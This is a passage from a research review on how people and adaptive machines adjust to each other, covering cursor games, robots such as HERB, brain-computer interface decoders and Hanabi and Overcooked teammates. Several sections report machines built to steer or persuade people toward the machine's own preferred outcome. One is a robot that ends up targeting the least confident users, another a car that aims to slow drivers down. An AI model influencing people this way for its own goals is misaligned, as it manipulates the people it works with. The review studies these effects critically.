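People did worst with the fixed machine. Replacing it with an instant follower cuts the person's cost by 44% and leaves the machine's cost unchanged. The steering machine was also better for people than the fixed one, so its maker could truthfully advertise an improvement without mentioning that people would do even better with a follower.

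This fixed machine was a bad partner because of the position the researchers chose for it, so the result doesn't show that fixed machines are bad partners in general. If they had held it at 0.7, the person could have reduced their own cost to zero. A machine that had to pick one position, and could predict the person's response, would choose −0.08. The person's cost would then be 0.108 and the machine's 0.016, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

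The ranking also depends on the cost functions. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiments on 60 more people with a different pair of functions, of a type common in economics. Their published formulas give these costs for the first two experiments, where a more negative number is better:

| What the machine did | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Followed instantly | −0.87 | −0.72 |
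| Planned on the person's reactions | −0.60 | −0.61 |

In this game, the instant follower barely helps the person and does noticeably worse itself. The machine that plans on the person's reactions gave people their lowest cost in the original game, but here it produces the worst outcome for both. People again moved towards the predicted points, so the theory forecast well where a pair would end up. The best machine for the person has to be worked out separately for each game.

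In the original game, both sides also missed an outcome with a lower cost for each of them than any of the first three. With the cursor at 0.05 and the machine at 0.2, the person's cost would be 0.051 and the machine's about 0.013. A pair who could talk might agree on this outcome, but here each side acted only on its own cost. Two people can have the same problem. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs play movement games, including one based on the prisoner's dilemma, and the pairs mostly ended up at Nash equilibria. People who played both sides, using one hand for each, found cooperative solutions.

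### More information, worse results

The same University of Washington laboratory extended the first experiment to two dimensions in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five adaptation rates with 30 people in each version of the game. In some versions the person moved the cursor horizontally and vertically, and in some the machine chose two numbers instead of one. As before, faster adaptation by the machine moved play from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered the person's cost.

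They also changed what people could see. One group saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, each showing what the cost would be at that spot if the machine stayed where it was. The second group had more information, but their play shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, and at an intermediate adaptation rate their costs rose.

Isa and colleagues suggest that people followed the map when they couldn't anticipate the machine. The map was accurate at each instant but didn't show how the machine would respond to a move, so it pointed towards the Nash equilibrium. Outside the laboratory, a display that accurately shows an adaptive agent's current state could mislead people in the same way.

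The comparison is flawed, however, because the software recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and only 24 with the map. If the machine also updated at those rates, as the published algorithm implies, then the same value of α made it adapt two and a half times more slowly in the map version. At intermediate adaptation rates, this slowdown alone would push play towards the Nash equilibrium.

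### The same method used to serve the person

A machine can also use this kind of probing to find what the person wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine share one cost, but only the person can see it. In the simplest version, the cost is ½h² + ½m², where h is the position of the person's cursor and m is a number the machine sets. The machine first holds m at its best guess and records where the person puts the cursor. In the next trial, it moves m one for one with the cursor. If the guess was too high, the person can lower the shared cost by moving the cursor to bring m down. The machine uses the value of m where they settle as its next guess. If the person responds optimally, the error in m should roughly halve each round.

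In experiments with 140 people, the machine's guesses consistently approached the true minimum within ten rounds. The technique is close to the one that steered people to the machine's optimum, differing mainly in whose cost function the machine tries to minimize. An observer who saw only the probing might struggle to tell whether the machine was following the person or leading them.

The result also shows that an agent can sometimes follow a person without the detailed model of them that assistance games require. Other designs include such a model. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a tracking task with ten people in which the machine estimated how much each person cared about accuracy. The estimate levelled off about 15 seconds after the person began to take an active part.

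Isa and colleagues tested their machine under favourable conditions. When the machine held still, the person's best cursor position was the same whatever number the machine had chosen, which is rarely true of real tasks. They also removed anyone who failed five times to get close enough to the best position in a practice trial, so the machine was tested only with people who could already do the task well.

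### How far the results carry

In all these cursor games, people received constant, exact feedback on the one thing they were supposed to care about. They had no old habits to give up, and moving the cursor took almost no effort, so the switching costs that decided the worked example in the previous section were close to zero. In Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, each side controlled a single number, and participants recruited online received $2 for a session of 10 to 14 minutes. Sessions that short can show people adjusting, but not whether they would stay adjusted or would eventually notice the steering and resist it.

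The experiments also provide little evidence about which machine people would rather work with. After playing, 120 participants filled in a workload survey on a scale from −10 to 10. The median was −5 for mental demand and −4 for frustration, so most found the task fairly easy. But the published results combine all the experiments, so they don't show whether the steering machine was more frustrating than the follower.

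People do not always respond as well as they did with the bar in front of them. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 students play a competitive two-option game against two adaptive programs, for 100 rounds each. One program predicted a student's next choice from how often they had chosen each option before. The other also took into account how its own past choices might have influenced the student.

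This game is a useful test partly because it has two roles. In one, the biggest prize was attached to the option the student should choose most often, and in the other, to the option the student should choose least often. Students in the first role played differently depending on which program they faced, and they earned more against the simpler one. Students in the second role played much the same against both. The researchers had told all the students that the opponent would adapt to their choices, but those in the second role also had to resist the biggest prize.

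## Robots and brain-computer interfaces: one-sided against shared learning

People in the cursor games had no old habits to give up. Several robot experiments cover the harder case, in which a person already has a way of doing the job and the robot is programmed to favour another. Researchers can then compare a robot that sticks to its own way, one that follows the person's, and one that chooses between the two based on how the person behaves.

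### Carrying a table

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) gave people Ana and Ben's problem, with a mobile robot called HERB as the partner. HERB's sensor points forward, so the researchers considered the job better done when HERB faced the door. They told people that the table started slightly turned the other way, which made the opposite arrangement look closer, and excluded anyone who still chose to have HERB face the door.

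The 69 participants worked online, clicking buttons to turn the table instead of physically lifting it. If HERB chose the same direction, they saw a video of the table moving. If not, the table stayed put and they saw a message about the disagreement.

The first of the three robots was fixed and always turned the table its own way. The second was cross-trained. It swapped roles with the person for a round, learned their preference from that, and followed it. The third used shared adaptation. When it and the person disagreed, it guided them if they seemed willing to adapt and complied if they didn't.

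Everyone who worked with the fixed robot ended up doing the task its way, because the table would not move otherwise. Of the people who worked with the shared-adaptation robot, 57% (13 of 23) switched to its way, compared with 26% (6 of 23) for the cross-trained robot. People rated the shared-adaptation robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Its trust ratings were no worse than the cross-trained robot's in a separate test that allowed a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the shared-adaptation and fixed robots.

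The 57% measures persuasion. HERB's view of the door did not affect what happened in the videos, so people who switched did not get the table through any better. The cross-trained group had also just shown the robot what they wanted, and the robot then did it, so they had little reason to change.

A pilot study with 30 people shows how shared adaptation can go wrong. In 23% of the runs, the person and the robot kept swapping directions. The robot was programmed to assume that people react only to the previous move. When a person returned to their original plan, the robot counted this as willingness to adapt, because its own previous move had been in that direction. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. The researchers fixed the swapping by having the robot consider the last three moves.

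### Steering a robot arm

The joystick experiment with two bottles used a real robot arm. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked each of 51 people which bottle they wanted to pick up first, then set the other one as the robot's goal. Reaching the robot's bottle scored 11 and reaching the person's scored 10. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots.

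| Robot | People | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always went to its own bottle | 18 | Top score every time | Significantly lower than with shared adaptation |
| Followed the person's preference | 17 | 15 people kept to their own bottle in all three trials | Highest average, but not significantly above shared adaptation |
| Shared adaptation | 16 | 12 people went to the robot's bottle at least once, 9 of them in the final trial | 3.94 out of 5 |

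Shared adaptation had a statistically significant advantage over following, but the advantage was small by design because no robot could score more than 10% above another. Each group had so few people that a modest loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

The fixed robot ignored the joystick, so the best team was in effect the robot working alone. In a real kitchen, the person might know something the robot doesn't, such as that the other bottle is leaking.

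The fixed robot may also have lost some trust because of the instructions. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people in the other two groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention giving this warning to the group with the fixed robot, which never followed people's inputs.

In their simulations, the shared-adaptation robot sometimes ended up at its own bottle even when the user never gave way. If the user began by pushing straight ahead, the arm could be nearly at that bottle by the time the robot had worked out that the user was stubborn.

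### Clearing a table by failing first

In the game-theory paper about the overly heavy bottle, Nikolaidis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 60 people cleared a table with a real robot over three rounds. They compared two ways for the robot to lead. One policy assumed that people learn only about the action the robot tries, while the other assumed that a single attempt can teach them everything about the robot. Some of the robots also received information about each person's progress from the experimenter, who asked after every round what the person would do next time and entered the answer.

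The policy with the more modest assumption earned 42% more when the robot had to infer whether people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter told it. The researchers measured performance and interviewed people afterwards, but did not report trust scores. They also did not test a robot that simply followed.

The difference arose in the second round. The more optimistic robot began with the nearer bottle, which it could lift, and then tried both. By then it expected people to have emptied the heavy one, but six out of ten had not. The other robot tried both bottles straight away, and most people saw it fail. In the next round, 73% of its partners had emptied the heavy bottle, fewer than the 90% the robot expected, and by the third round everyone had.

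If the people who emptied the bottle also moved the bin out of the way, the published proportions imply that the better policy earned roughly 8 points over three rounds and the optimistic policy roughly 5.6. A robot that did nothing would have earned 6. A robot that leads but overestimates how fast people learn can therefore do worse than an idle one.

### Whether the influence lasts

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people would trust HERB more after seeing it give way, and that this trust would make them more willing to adapt later. They tested this with 43 people who did the table-carrying task in two parts. Between the parts, the robot discarded its estimate of each person, and then it tried to guide them again.

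As predicted, people who had kept to their own way trusted HERB more after the first part, but only 13% of them switched to HERB's way in the second. Everyone who had already taken up HERB's way kept to it. The overall share using it rose from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant increase.

People were more likely to adapt if they started out trusting the robot and had little confidence in their ability to do the task. A robot that looks for people willing to adapt will therefore tend to find the least confident ones, whether or not they are wrong.

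In another study, 58 people carried the table with HERB and then met it in a hallway, where each had to choose a side. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had adapted to HERB adapted again. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The worked example in the game-theory section raises the same problem, that an agent that gives in can teach people to hold out. Giving way protected HERB's trust ratings, but it may also have reduced HERB's influence.

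Another group of 65 people met HERB only in the hallway, and 48% of them switched sides. If the 58 people who had also done the table task split on it as people had in the earlier experiments, about 35 to 38% of them switched sides in the hallway. This lower rate is consistent with people having learned to hold out, but the samples are too small to confirm that.

In all these studies, the person and the robot shared the goal of getting the job done. In the driving tests by Sagheb and colleagues, the autonomous car's goal was to slow people down. Forty-five people online and 10 in a driving simulator met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The simulator drivers first practised alone until they reached expert scores, so that later changes would not just reflect better driving.

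By the final encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded initially. The simulator drivers also travelled significantly farther than at the start. People had become less responsive to the car, but the tests compare only the first and last encounters and do not show that people had stopped responding altogether.

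The researchers then tried to preserve the influence by making a robot less predictable. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two control programs. One program made the drone give way at the same distance every time, while the other switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close.

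The unpredictable drone spent less time backing up, so it got the right of way more often. But the predictable drone did not back up significantly more towards the end than at the beginning (p = 0.09), so the experiment does not show that its effect on people faded. The main statistical test also seems to have treated hundreds of crossings as independent, although they came from only 11 people. Flying closer to people before yielding is also an unattractive method of getting the right of way.

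The table carriers kept to HERB's way and the drivers did not keep yielding, perhaps because a driver lost points at every yield, while someone who had learned to turn the table HERB's way lost nothing by doing it again. No experiment here varied that loss directly, and each study described as long-term or repeated involved dozens of encounters at most, not months of working together.

### From training the user to training the decoder

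Research on brain-computer interfaces covers longer periods. These systems use software called a decoder to turn brain activity into commands for a computer or another device. In a common version, the user imagines moving their hands or feet. This changes the brain rhythms over the areas that control movement, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the change. Imagining moving both hands might make a character on the screen spin, which is a convention, much like a Graffiti stroke. The user has to produce the signal reliably, and the decoder has to recognise it.

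The field began with something close to Palm's approach. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes early systems with simple decoders, whose users needed long training to control their brain activity. Researchers then used machine learning to shift the learning to the decoder, hoping to shorten the users' training. This approach dominated for about 15 years, and more than half of the published research came to be about signal processing and machine learning.

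There were good reasons for the shift. Some interfaces rely on the brain's automatic responses to flashing symbols, which people can't improve much with practice. Imagined movements also produce some of the same brain patterns as real ones, so it seemed possible to decode them without teaching the user much. But no interface yet works for everyone without training.

Researchers suggested early on that the person and the decoder should both learn, and more of them have recently adopted the idea. It is hard to show that the person has learned anything, because accuracy can also rise when engineers improve the decoder, change its settings or make the task easier. Perdikis and colleagues argue that researchers also need to measure whether the brain-signal patterns for different commands become easier to tell apart.

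### Two racers at the Cybathlon

The 2016 Cybathlon was a competition for people with disabilities who use advanced assistive technology. In its brain-computer interface race, each competitor controlled a running character by thought. Competitors had to send one of three commands (spin, jump or slide) on coloured stretches of track and no command on white stretches. A correct command sped the character up, and a wrong one slowed it down.

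Perdikis and colleagues trained two men with tetraplegia caused by spinal injuries, mostly in the men's homes. The table compares the men's first four racing sessions with their last four, which include the competition.

| | First racer | Second racer |
|---|---|---|
| Training sessions | 35, April to October | 16, July to October |
| Races | 182 | 57 |
| Command accuracy | 53.8% to 93.8% | 81.9% to 96.8% |
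| Average race time | 139 to 117 seconds | 146 to 118 seconds |
| Qualifying race | 90 seconds, fastest | 123 seconds, second fastest |
| Final | 190 seconds, fourth place | 125 seconds, gold medal |

A perfectly controlled character would finish in 54 seconds and one that received no commands would take 162, so the first racer would have finished the final sooner by sending nothing. He had set the competition record just hours earlier. Recordings from the final show that the brain pattern he normally produced by imagining both hands had disappeared, so he could no longer make his character spin or slide. The researchers say such failures are common and mention stress, attention and motivation as possible causes.

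The accuracy figures also overstate the users' control, because they measure only whether the right command arrived in time, not whether the user also sent unwanted ones. By the end, both men were still crossing only about 30% of the stretches without a false command.

Still, there is good evidence that the men themselves learned. Their brain patterns for imagined hand and foot movements gradually became easier to tell apart. This continued after the team last recalibrated the decoder, so changes to the decoder can't explain the later gains. The researchers also saw no sudden jumps of the kind that might have suggested the men had simply found a better mental strategy.

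### Why the decoder changed so rarely

The team recalibrated the decoder only twice for each man. After every session, the engineers trained a new decoder on the new recordings and tested it in simulation, but they discarded most of these decoders because they performed about as well as the existing one.

When engineers rarely recalibrate the decoder, the person has a stable target to learn. Suppose a man imagines clenching both hands in a certain way and his character spins promptly. He can repeat what worked and refine it if the decoder is the same the next day. But if the engineers have retrained it overnight, the same brain activity may produce a slower response or the wrong command, and he can't tell whether he or the decoder has changed. The problem is worse if the new decoder relies on different electrodes or frequencies, because his practice with the old ones may no longer help.

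Leaving the decoder unchanged may mean accepting lower accuracy for a while so that the person can learn more. This is similar to the theoretical result for assistance games, in which one partner (the machine, in the race) changes slowly while the other adjusts.

Perdikis and colleagues call their method mutual learning, but they use the term for almost any training in which the user gets live feedback from a decoder fitted to data. In this report's terms, both sides adapted, but very unequally. For most of the training, each man was adapting to a decoder that had already stopped learning. The results therefore support combining occasional decoder updates with a lot of human practice, and offer little support for a decoder that changes all the time.

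They also can't show how much of the improvement came from the stable decoder, because there was no control group. The game's controls also changed during training. The first racer initially used three imagined movements, which worked poorly. The team later kept only two, hands and feet, and tried different ways of producing the third command. In one version, the character slid if the user stayed idle long enough. In another, which drew on the first racer's suggestions, it slid when he sent the other two commands in quick succession.

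His accuracy on the slide command was 67% with the idle method and 91% with the paired commands. Practice explains some of this difference, but he alternated between the two methods for a time. His last ten races with the idle method averaged 130 seconds, and his first ten with the paired commands averaged 112. Better controls therefore account for some of his 40-point gain in accuracy.

The study had no control group, so the researchers compare their team with its rivals. Six of the ten other teams answered a questionnaire, and their answers suggested that they had concentrated on the decoder and put less effort into training the user. But those teams also had different competitors, and the organisers' analysis could not identify any factor that explained who did well. The same laboratory had previously used a very similar training method with less intensive practice, and a considerable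 number of disabled users never gained control. Some people can perform as well as the two racers after months of work, but the fourth-place finish shows that this performance can be fragile.

### A randomised test of updating

A small randomised experiment points the other way. In *Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy…*, Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues (2019) trained 18 healthy people for four days on a game. Players aimed a laser at a spaceship by imagining that they were squeezing a ball with their left or right hand. After the first day, nine people continued with a fixed decoder. For the other nine, the researchers retrained the decoder after every six-minute run, using data from the two most recent runs.

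From the start of the second day to the end of the fourth, accuracy rose by 11.3% on average with the updated decoder and fell by 2.3% with the fixed one. Both groups tended to get worse overnight, but only the group with the updated decoder made up the loss during each day's practice.

The result is less secure than it looks from the averages. The updated group varied widely and had started lower, at 75% accuracy compared with 80%, which left more room to improve. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the more common two-tailed test, the difference between the groups would still be significant, but the updated group's own improvement would not. The researchers had also sent home three people who scored below 70% on the first day, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle at the start.

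It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the people or the decoders. The researchers argue that it must reflect changes in people's brain signals, because each new decoder used the same amount of data as the last. But electrodes never sit in exactly the same place twice, so a decoder fitted to today's position can outperform one fitted to Monday's even if the person has learned nothing since.

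The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues chose which brain rhythms to use for each person on the first day and kept them. Retraining changed only how the decoder interpreted those rhythms, so people could keep practising the same thing. Perdikis's team was most worried about updates that also change which signals the decoder uses. It might therefore be sensible to correct the decoder for shifted electrodes every day but keep using the same signals for weeks.

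How fast the decoder adapts probably matters too. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which adapting too fast or too slowly can harm the person's learning. Their experiment compared only two options, and the Cybathlon team used one schedule. Neither study varied the speed step by step, as the cursor experiments did, so the best rate is unknown. It may also differ between a healthy student in the first week and a tetraplegic user in the sixth month.

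Later Cybathlon teams continued to combine the two kinds of learning. *Long-Term BCI Training of a Tetraplegic User* (Benaroch, Sadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes 20 sessions with one person over three months, combining progressively harder training with an adaptive decoder. *Long-Term Mutual Training for the CYBATHLON BCI Race With a Tetraplegic Pilot* (Hehenberger, Kobler and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar project by the Mirage91 team, with adaptation within each session. Mirage91 had the slowest qualifying time of the eleven ranked competitors in 2016.

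Case studies like these last far longer than laboratory experiments and include the people the technology is meant to help. But each follows one person while the person, the decoder and the training all change, so we can't tell how that person would have done with a fixed decoder. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training for the Cybathlon* reports that most tests in the field still involve able-bodied people or short, controlled sessions, and that reliability remains unsatisfactory for the intended users. A convincing trial would need to randomise disabled users to different decoder-updating schedules for months, which is hard when a whole competition attracts only a dozen of them.

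### How often researchers have studied shared adaptation

There is not much more evidence outside robots and brain signals. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and could identify a direction of adaptation in 27. Only the AI adapted in eight, only the person in twelve, and both in seven. The other 23 used a single encounter in which nobody adapted. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond one episode.

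Seven out of 50 is not an estimate of how common shared adaptation is across the field, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible and included theory and benchmarks alongside experiments. A different selection rule can produce a very different figure. Kumar and colleagues classified 84% of the papers in their review as two-way adaptation and only about 6% as one-way, but they had set out to find two-way work and, for comparison, included papers in which only the agent adapted. Some of the studies they list had only one, two or seven participants.

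Moghaddam and Alipour also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Most comparisons of adaptation designs don't include the better partner working alone as a baseline. Shared adaptation can beat following and still be worse than leaving the job to one partner, as happened with the robot arm.

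Some of the most striking results for shared adaptation come from work without human participants. Li and Song (2025) argue in *Co-Alignment* that people and AI systems should adapt to each other, rather than AI conforming to fixed human preferences. In their main test, an AI moves through a small grid, seeing only the squares around it, while a partner sees the whole map and sends it short messages. When both adapted, the AI reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

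The partner, however, was a neural network. Li and Song gave it a 10% chance of revising its code after a message from the AI and a 5% chance of garbling a word, and trained it together with the AI. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing with people. A simulated partner has no preference for old habits, and its designers can train it and the AI towards the same goal. HERB's partners adapted much less readily.

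The one-way version also lacked the learned code, the automated instructor, and the component that matched the two partners' internal representations. Any of these could explain part of the difference. When Li and Song varied their method's settings in separate tests, the best version succeeded only 15.6% of the time, far below the headline result of 85.5%. The main text does not explain this gap, so the headline result is hard to rely on even for simulated partners.

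## Ratings of AI teammates: predictability, score and liking

Unlike Li and Song's simulated partners, people can dislike a machine they work with, and may then stop using it however good its results are. Most of the evidence about which partners people like comes from recent experiments with games, but the argument behind it is older.

### The 1997 debate

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records debates at two conferences about whether software should learn its users' habits. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for programs in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. One of his demonstrations showed 1,500 films as dots on a screen, and dragging a slider removed the long ones within a tenth of a second.

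Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, thought this style suited older computers, on which nothing changed unless the owner changed it. The web changed all the time, and many of its new users couldn't program a video recorder. People with too much to do delegate to assistants, and she expected them to delegate to software agents too. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, tracked which web pages someone visited, picked out keywords the pages shared, and looked ahead through the links.

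Maes wanted the agent to adapt to its user, while Shneiderman wanted a tool that stays the same so that people can master it. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman wrote that when an adaptive program makes a surprising change, users have to stop and work out what it has done. They may become anxious because they can't tell what it will change next or how to put things back. If the program asks permission first, the question also interrupts them.

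He didn't object to every kind of adaptation. A car's engine computer adjusts to temperature and air pressure, but turning the key always does the same thing. For people who wanted a program to behave differently, he proposed better control panels so that they could set it themselves.

Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about what people want. In his position statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Shneiderman says that users want to be in control and to feel that they have accomplished something. In hers, Maes expects them to give up complete control in return for the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had.

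At the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Another attendee was taking pictures with it, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame and he hadn't known to aim it at the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use an agent well.

But exact predictability is a high standard that ordinary software doesn't meet. Someone who inserts a picture into a word-processor document often can't say where it will end up. With a program that complicated, people may be content if it behaves reasonably, even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Learning can also make a program more predictable, if it learns to do what its user was about to do anyway.

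Neither side had much evidence. More than ten years later, Gajos and Weld (2008) still found very little research on automatic adaptation in graphical interfaces, and some of the results contradicted each other. One difficulty is that an adaptive program can be predictable without being accurate, or the reverse. Suppose a word processor copies the buttons it predicts someone will need onto a special toolbar. Its accuracy is how often the toolbar contains the button the person wants. A toolbar that always shows the last few buttons used is predictable but may often be wrong. A more complex program might be right more often but choose buttons for reasons the person can't follow.

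In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested the two qualities separately and found that improving either one made people much more satisfied. To their surprise, accuracy affected performance, use of the adaptive part and some satisfaction ratings more than predictability did. Shneiderman was therefore right that people value predictability, but they may accept less of it from a program that is usually right. Predictability may matter more in a teammate than in a toolbar, because a toolbar is easy to ignore, while a teammate that acts on a wrong guess can spoil the other player's plan.

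### Hanabi and a common misreading

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that researchers often use to study teamwork with AI. Two players try to lay out cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a top score of 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Discarding regains a token, and three wrong plays end the game.

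Because hints are scarce, players give them extra meanings. Suppose Ana points out Ben's only red card. Her literal meaning is that the card is red, but she may also mean that he should play it now. If Ben doesn't share that convention, he may throw the card away.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared two agents at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over many games. Its designers tried to stop it developing private codes so that it could play with strangers, but they didn't entirely succeed. Some versions point out a colour to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, a signal no human player would guess.

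Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). But in direct comparisons, people clearly favoured SmartBot on preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill at the game. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort, and some found Other-Play easy because they had given up trying to work with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

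The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play lower marks than the ten novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. Experts also had more conventions to give up than novices did.

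The learned agent, Other-Play, did not score higher than SmartBot, so the experiment doesn't show that people will sacrifice points for a partner they like. It also doesn't show that people prefer partners that don't adapt, because neither agent learned during the games. Other-Play's training had ended before anyone played with it. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) blurs the distinction between learned and adaptive agents when it summarises earlier research as a preference for "non-adaptive, rule-based agents" over learning-based ones.

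SmartBot plays by conventions common among people, so its programmer had done some of the adapting in advance, as Palm's designers did when they based Graffiti on ordinary letters. People playing with Other-Play had to work out its habits themselves in three games. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attributed to people adjusting their play.

### Which traits go with a good rating

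Four years later, the same laboratory ran a much larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played with two agents from a set of eight that included one that moved at random. The researchers had also run 125 games with every pairing of agents to test whether an agent's behaviour with other agents would predict how people rated it.

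People rated each partner by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements about teamwork, trust, mutual understanding, predictability and future success. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the total rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
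| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Without the random agent, the score a pair had just achieved accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). This is striking because the players can't chat and have little else to judge by. With the random agent excluded, an agent's score with people also predicts their ratings better than its score with a copy of itself does. Siu and colleagues report the reverse, but their result depends on including the random agent, which plays terribly with everyone.

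People gave higher ratings to agents with more varied actions, which isn't consistent with simply preferring predictable partners. A partner that discarded a card every turn would be completely predictable but useless. Siu and colleagues expect people to prefer a repetitive partner in other work, such as manufacturing.

Obvious blunders seem to hurt an agent's reputation. Players could press a button whenever they thought a partner's move was "questionable", a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. About played cards, 43% of the presses concerned a card that the available information had already shown to be unplayable, and 13% of the presses after a discard concerned a card that the agent could have known was playable.

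Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent would lose 9 points out of 35 if it threw away playable cards one percentage point more often. But apart from the random agent, none of the agents did this on more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate goes beyond the data. The correlations with traits are also based on seven or eight agents, however many people rated them, because each agent has a single value for each trait. Some other difference between the popular and unpopular agents could explain the pattern.

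A good move can also look like a blunder if it pays off only many turns later. The researchers suggest either training agents not to make such moves or explaining them to the person beforehand. The first option gives up some performance to suit the person's limits, while the second requires the person to learn.

In the larger experiment, some of the best-rated partners were also learned agents, trained with off-belief learning, so people don't dislike learned agents as such. This training method starts from what the cards and hints literally establish and doesn't rely on conventions, so a person can understand the agent's hints without first learning a code.

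SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with the 2021 result, although the 2021 players clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from who took part. About two thirds of the 2021 players considered themselves experienced, and the novices among them also rated the two agents about the same. The later volunteers came mostly from a general pool of research participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

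### Leaving the person something to do

Hanabi players have to take turns, but in many jobs a fast partner can do all the work. Mayer and colleagues studied this situation by having 287 people play a game in which a person and an agent chase targets moving across a circular area. Whoever reaches a target first collects its points for the team. Each person played with two of five agents and chose the one they preferred, first with one limit on the number of targets and then with another.

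| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Planned its best route and ignored the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also kept out of the person's half | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused before choosing each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but took the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

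With few targets, the Ignorant agent achieved the highest team score but was the least popular. People most liked Bottom-Feeder, a lower-scoring agent that left the valuable targets to them. They rated the Ignorant agent as competent as Divide and Delay when there were few targets, so they didn't necessarily think it played badly. One participant said that an agent other than Ignorant "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate."

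Mayer and colleagues then tested what predicted people's choices. The gap between the person's score and the agent's had a noteworthy effect, but neither score did on its own. People preferred partners that contributed about as much as they did, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing.

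A liking for equal contributions is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. An agent that keeps out of the way will usually also produce a more even score, so people may have liked that behavior rather than the evenness. The screen also showed the two individual scores next to the team's, which encouraged people to compare them. And everyone received $5 whatever they scored, so choosing a weaker partner didn't reduce their pay.

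A designer might be able to make an agent that people like without lowering the team's score by much. Omit came close to the Ignorant agent's team score when there were few targets, and did slightly but not significantly better when there were many. It was one of the two most popular agents in both conditions. Omit reacted to the person at every click, but by a fixed rule that was easy to grasp.

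### A partner with settings

Omit inferred people's preferences from their clicks, while Shneiderman's control panel would let people state them directly. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) gave an AI teammate a similar panel in a research version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The kitchens are small, and the cooks often get in each other's way.

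The researchers trained one agent to behave differently depending on its settings. A person could encourage it to put onions in the pot, discourage it from doing so, or leave the setting neutral, and could do the same for delivering dishes. In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this agent:

- With the controllable version, they chose the settings before each round.
- With the fixed version, they saw settings that they couldn't change.
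- With the hidden version, they saw no settings.

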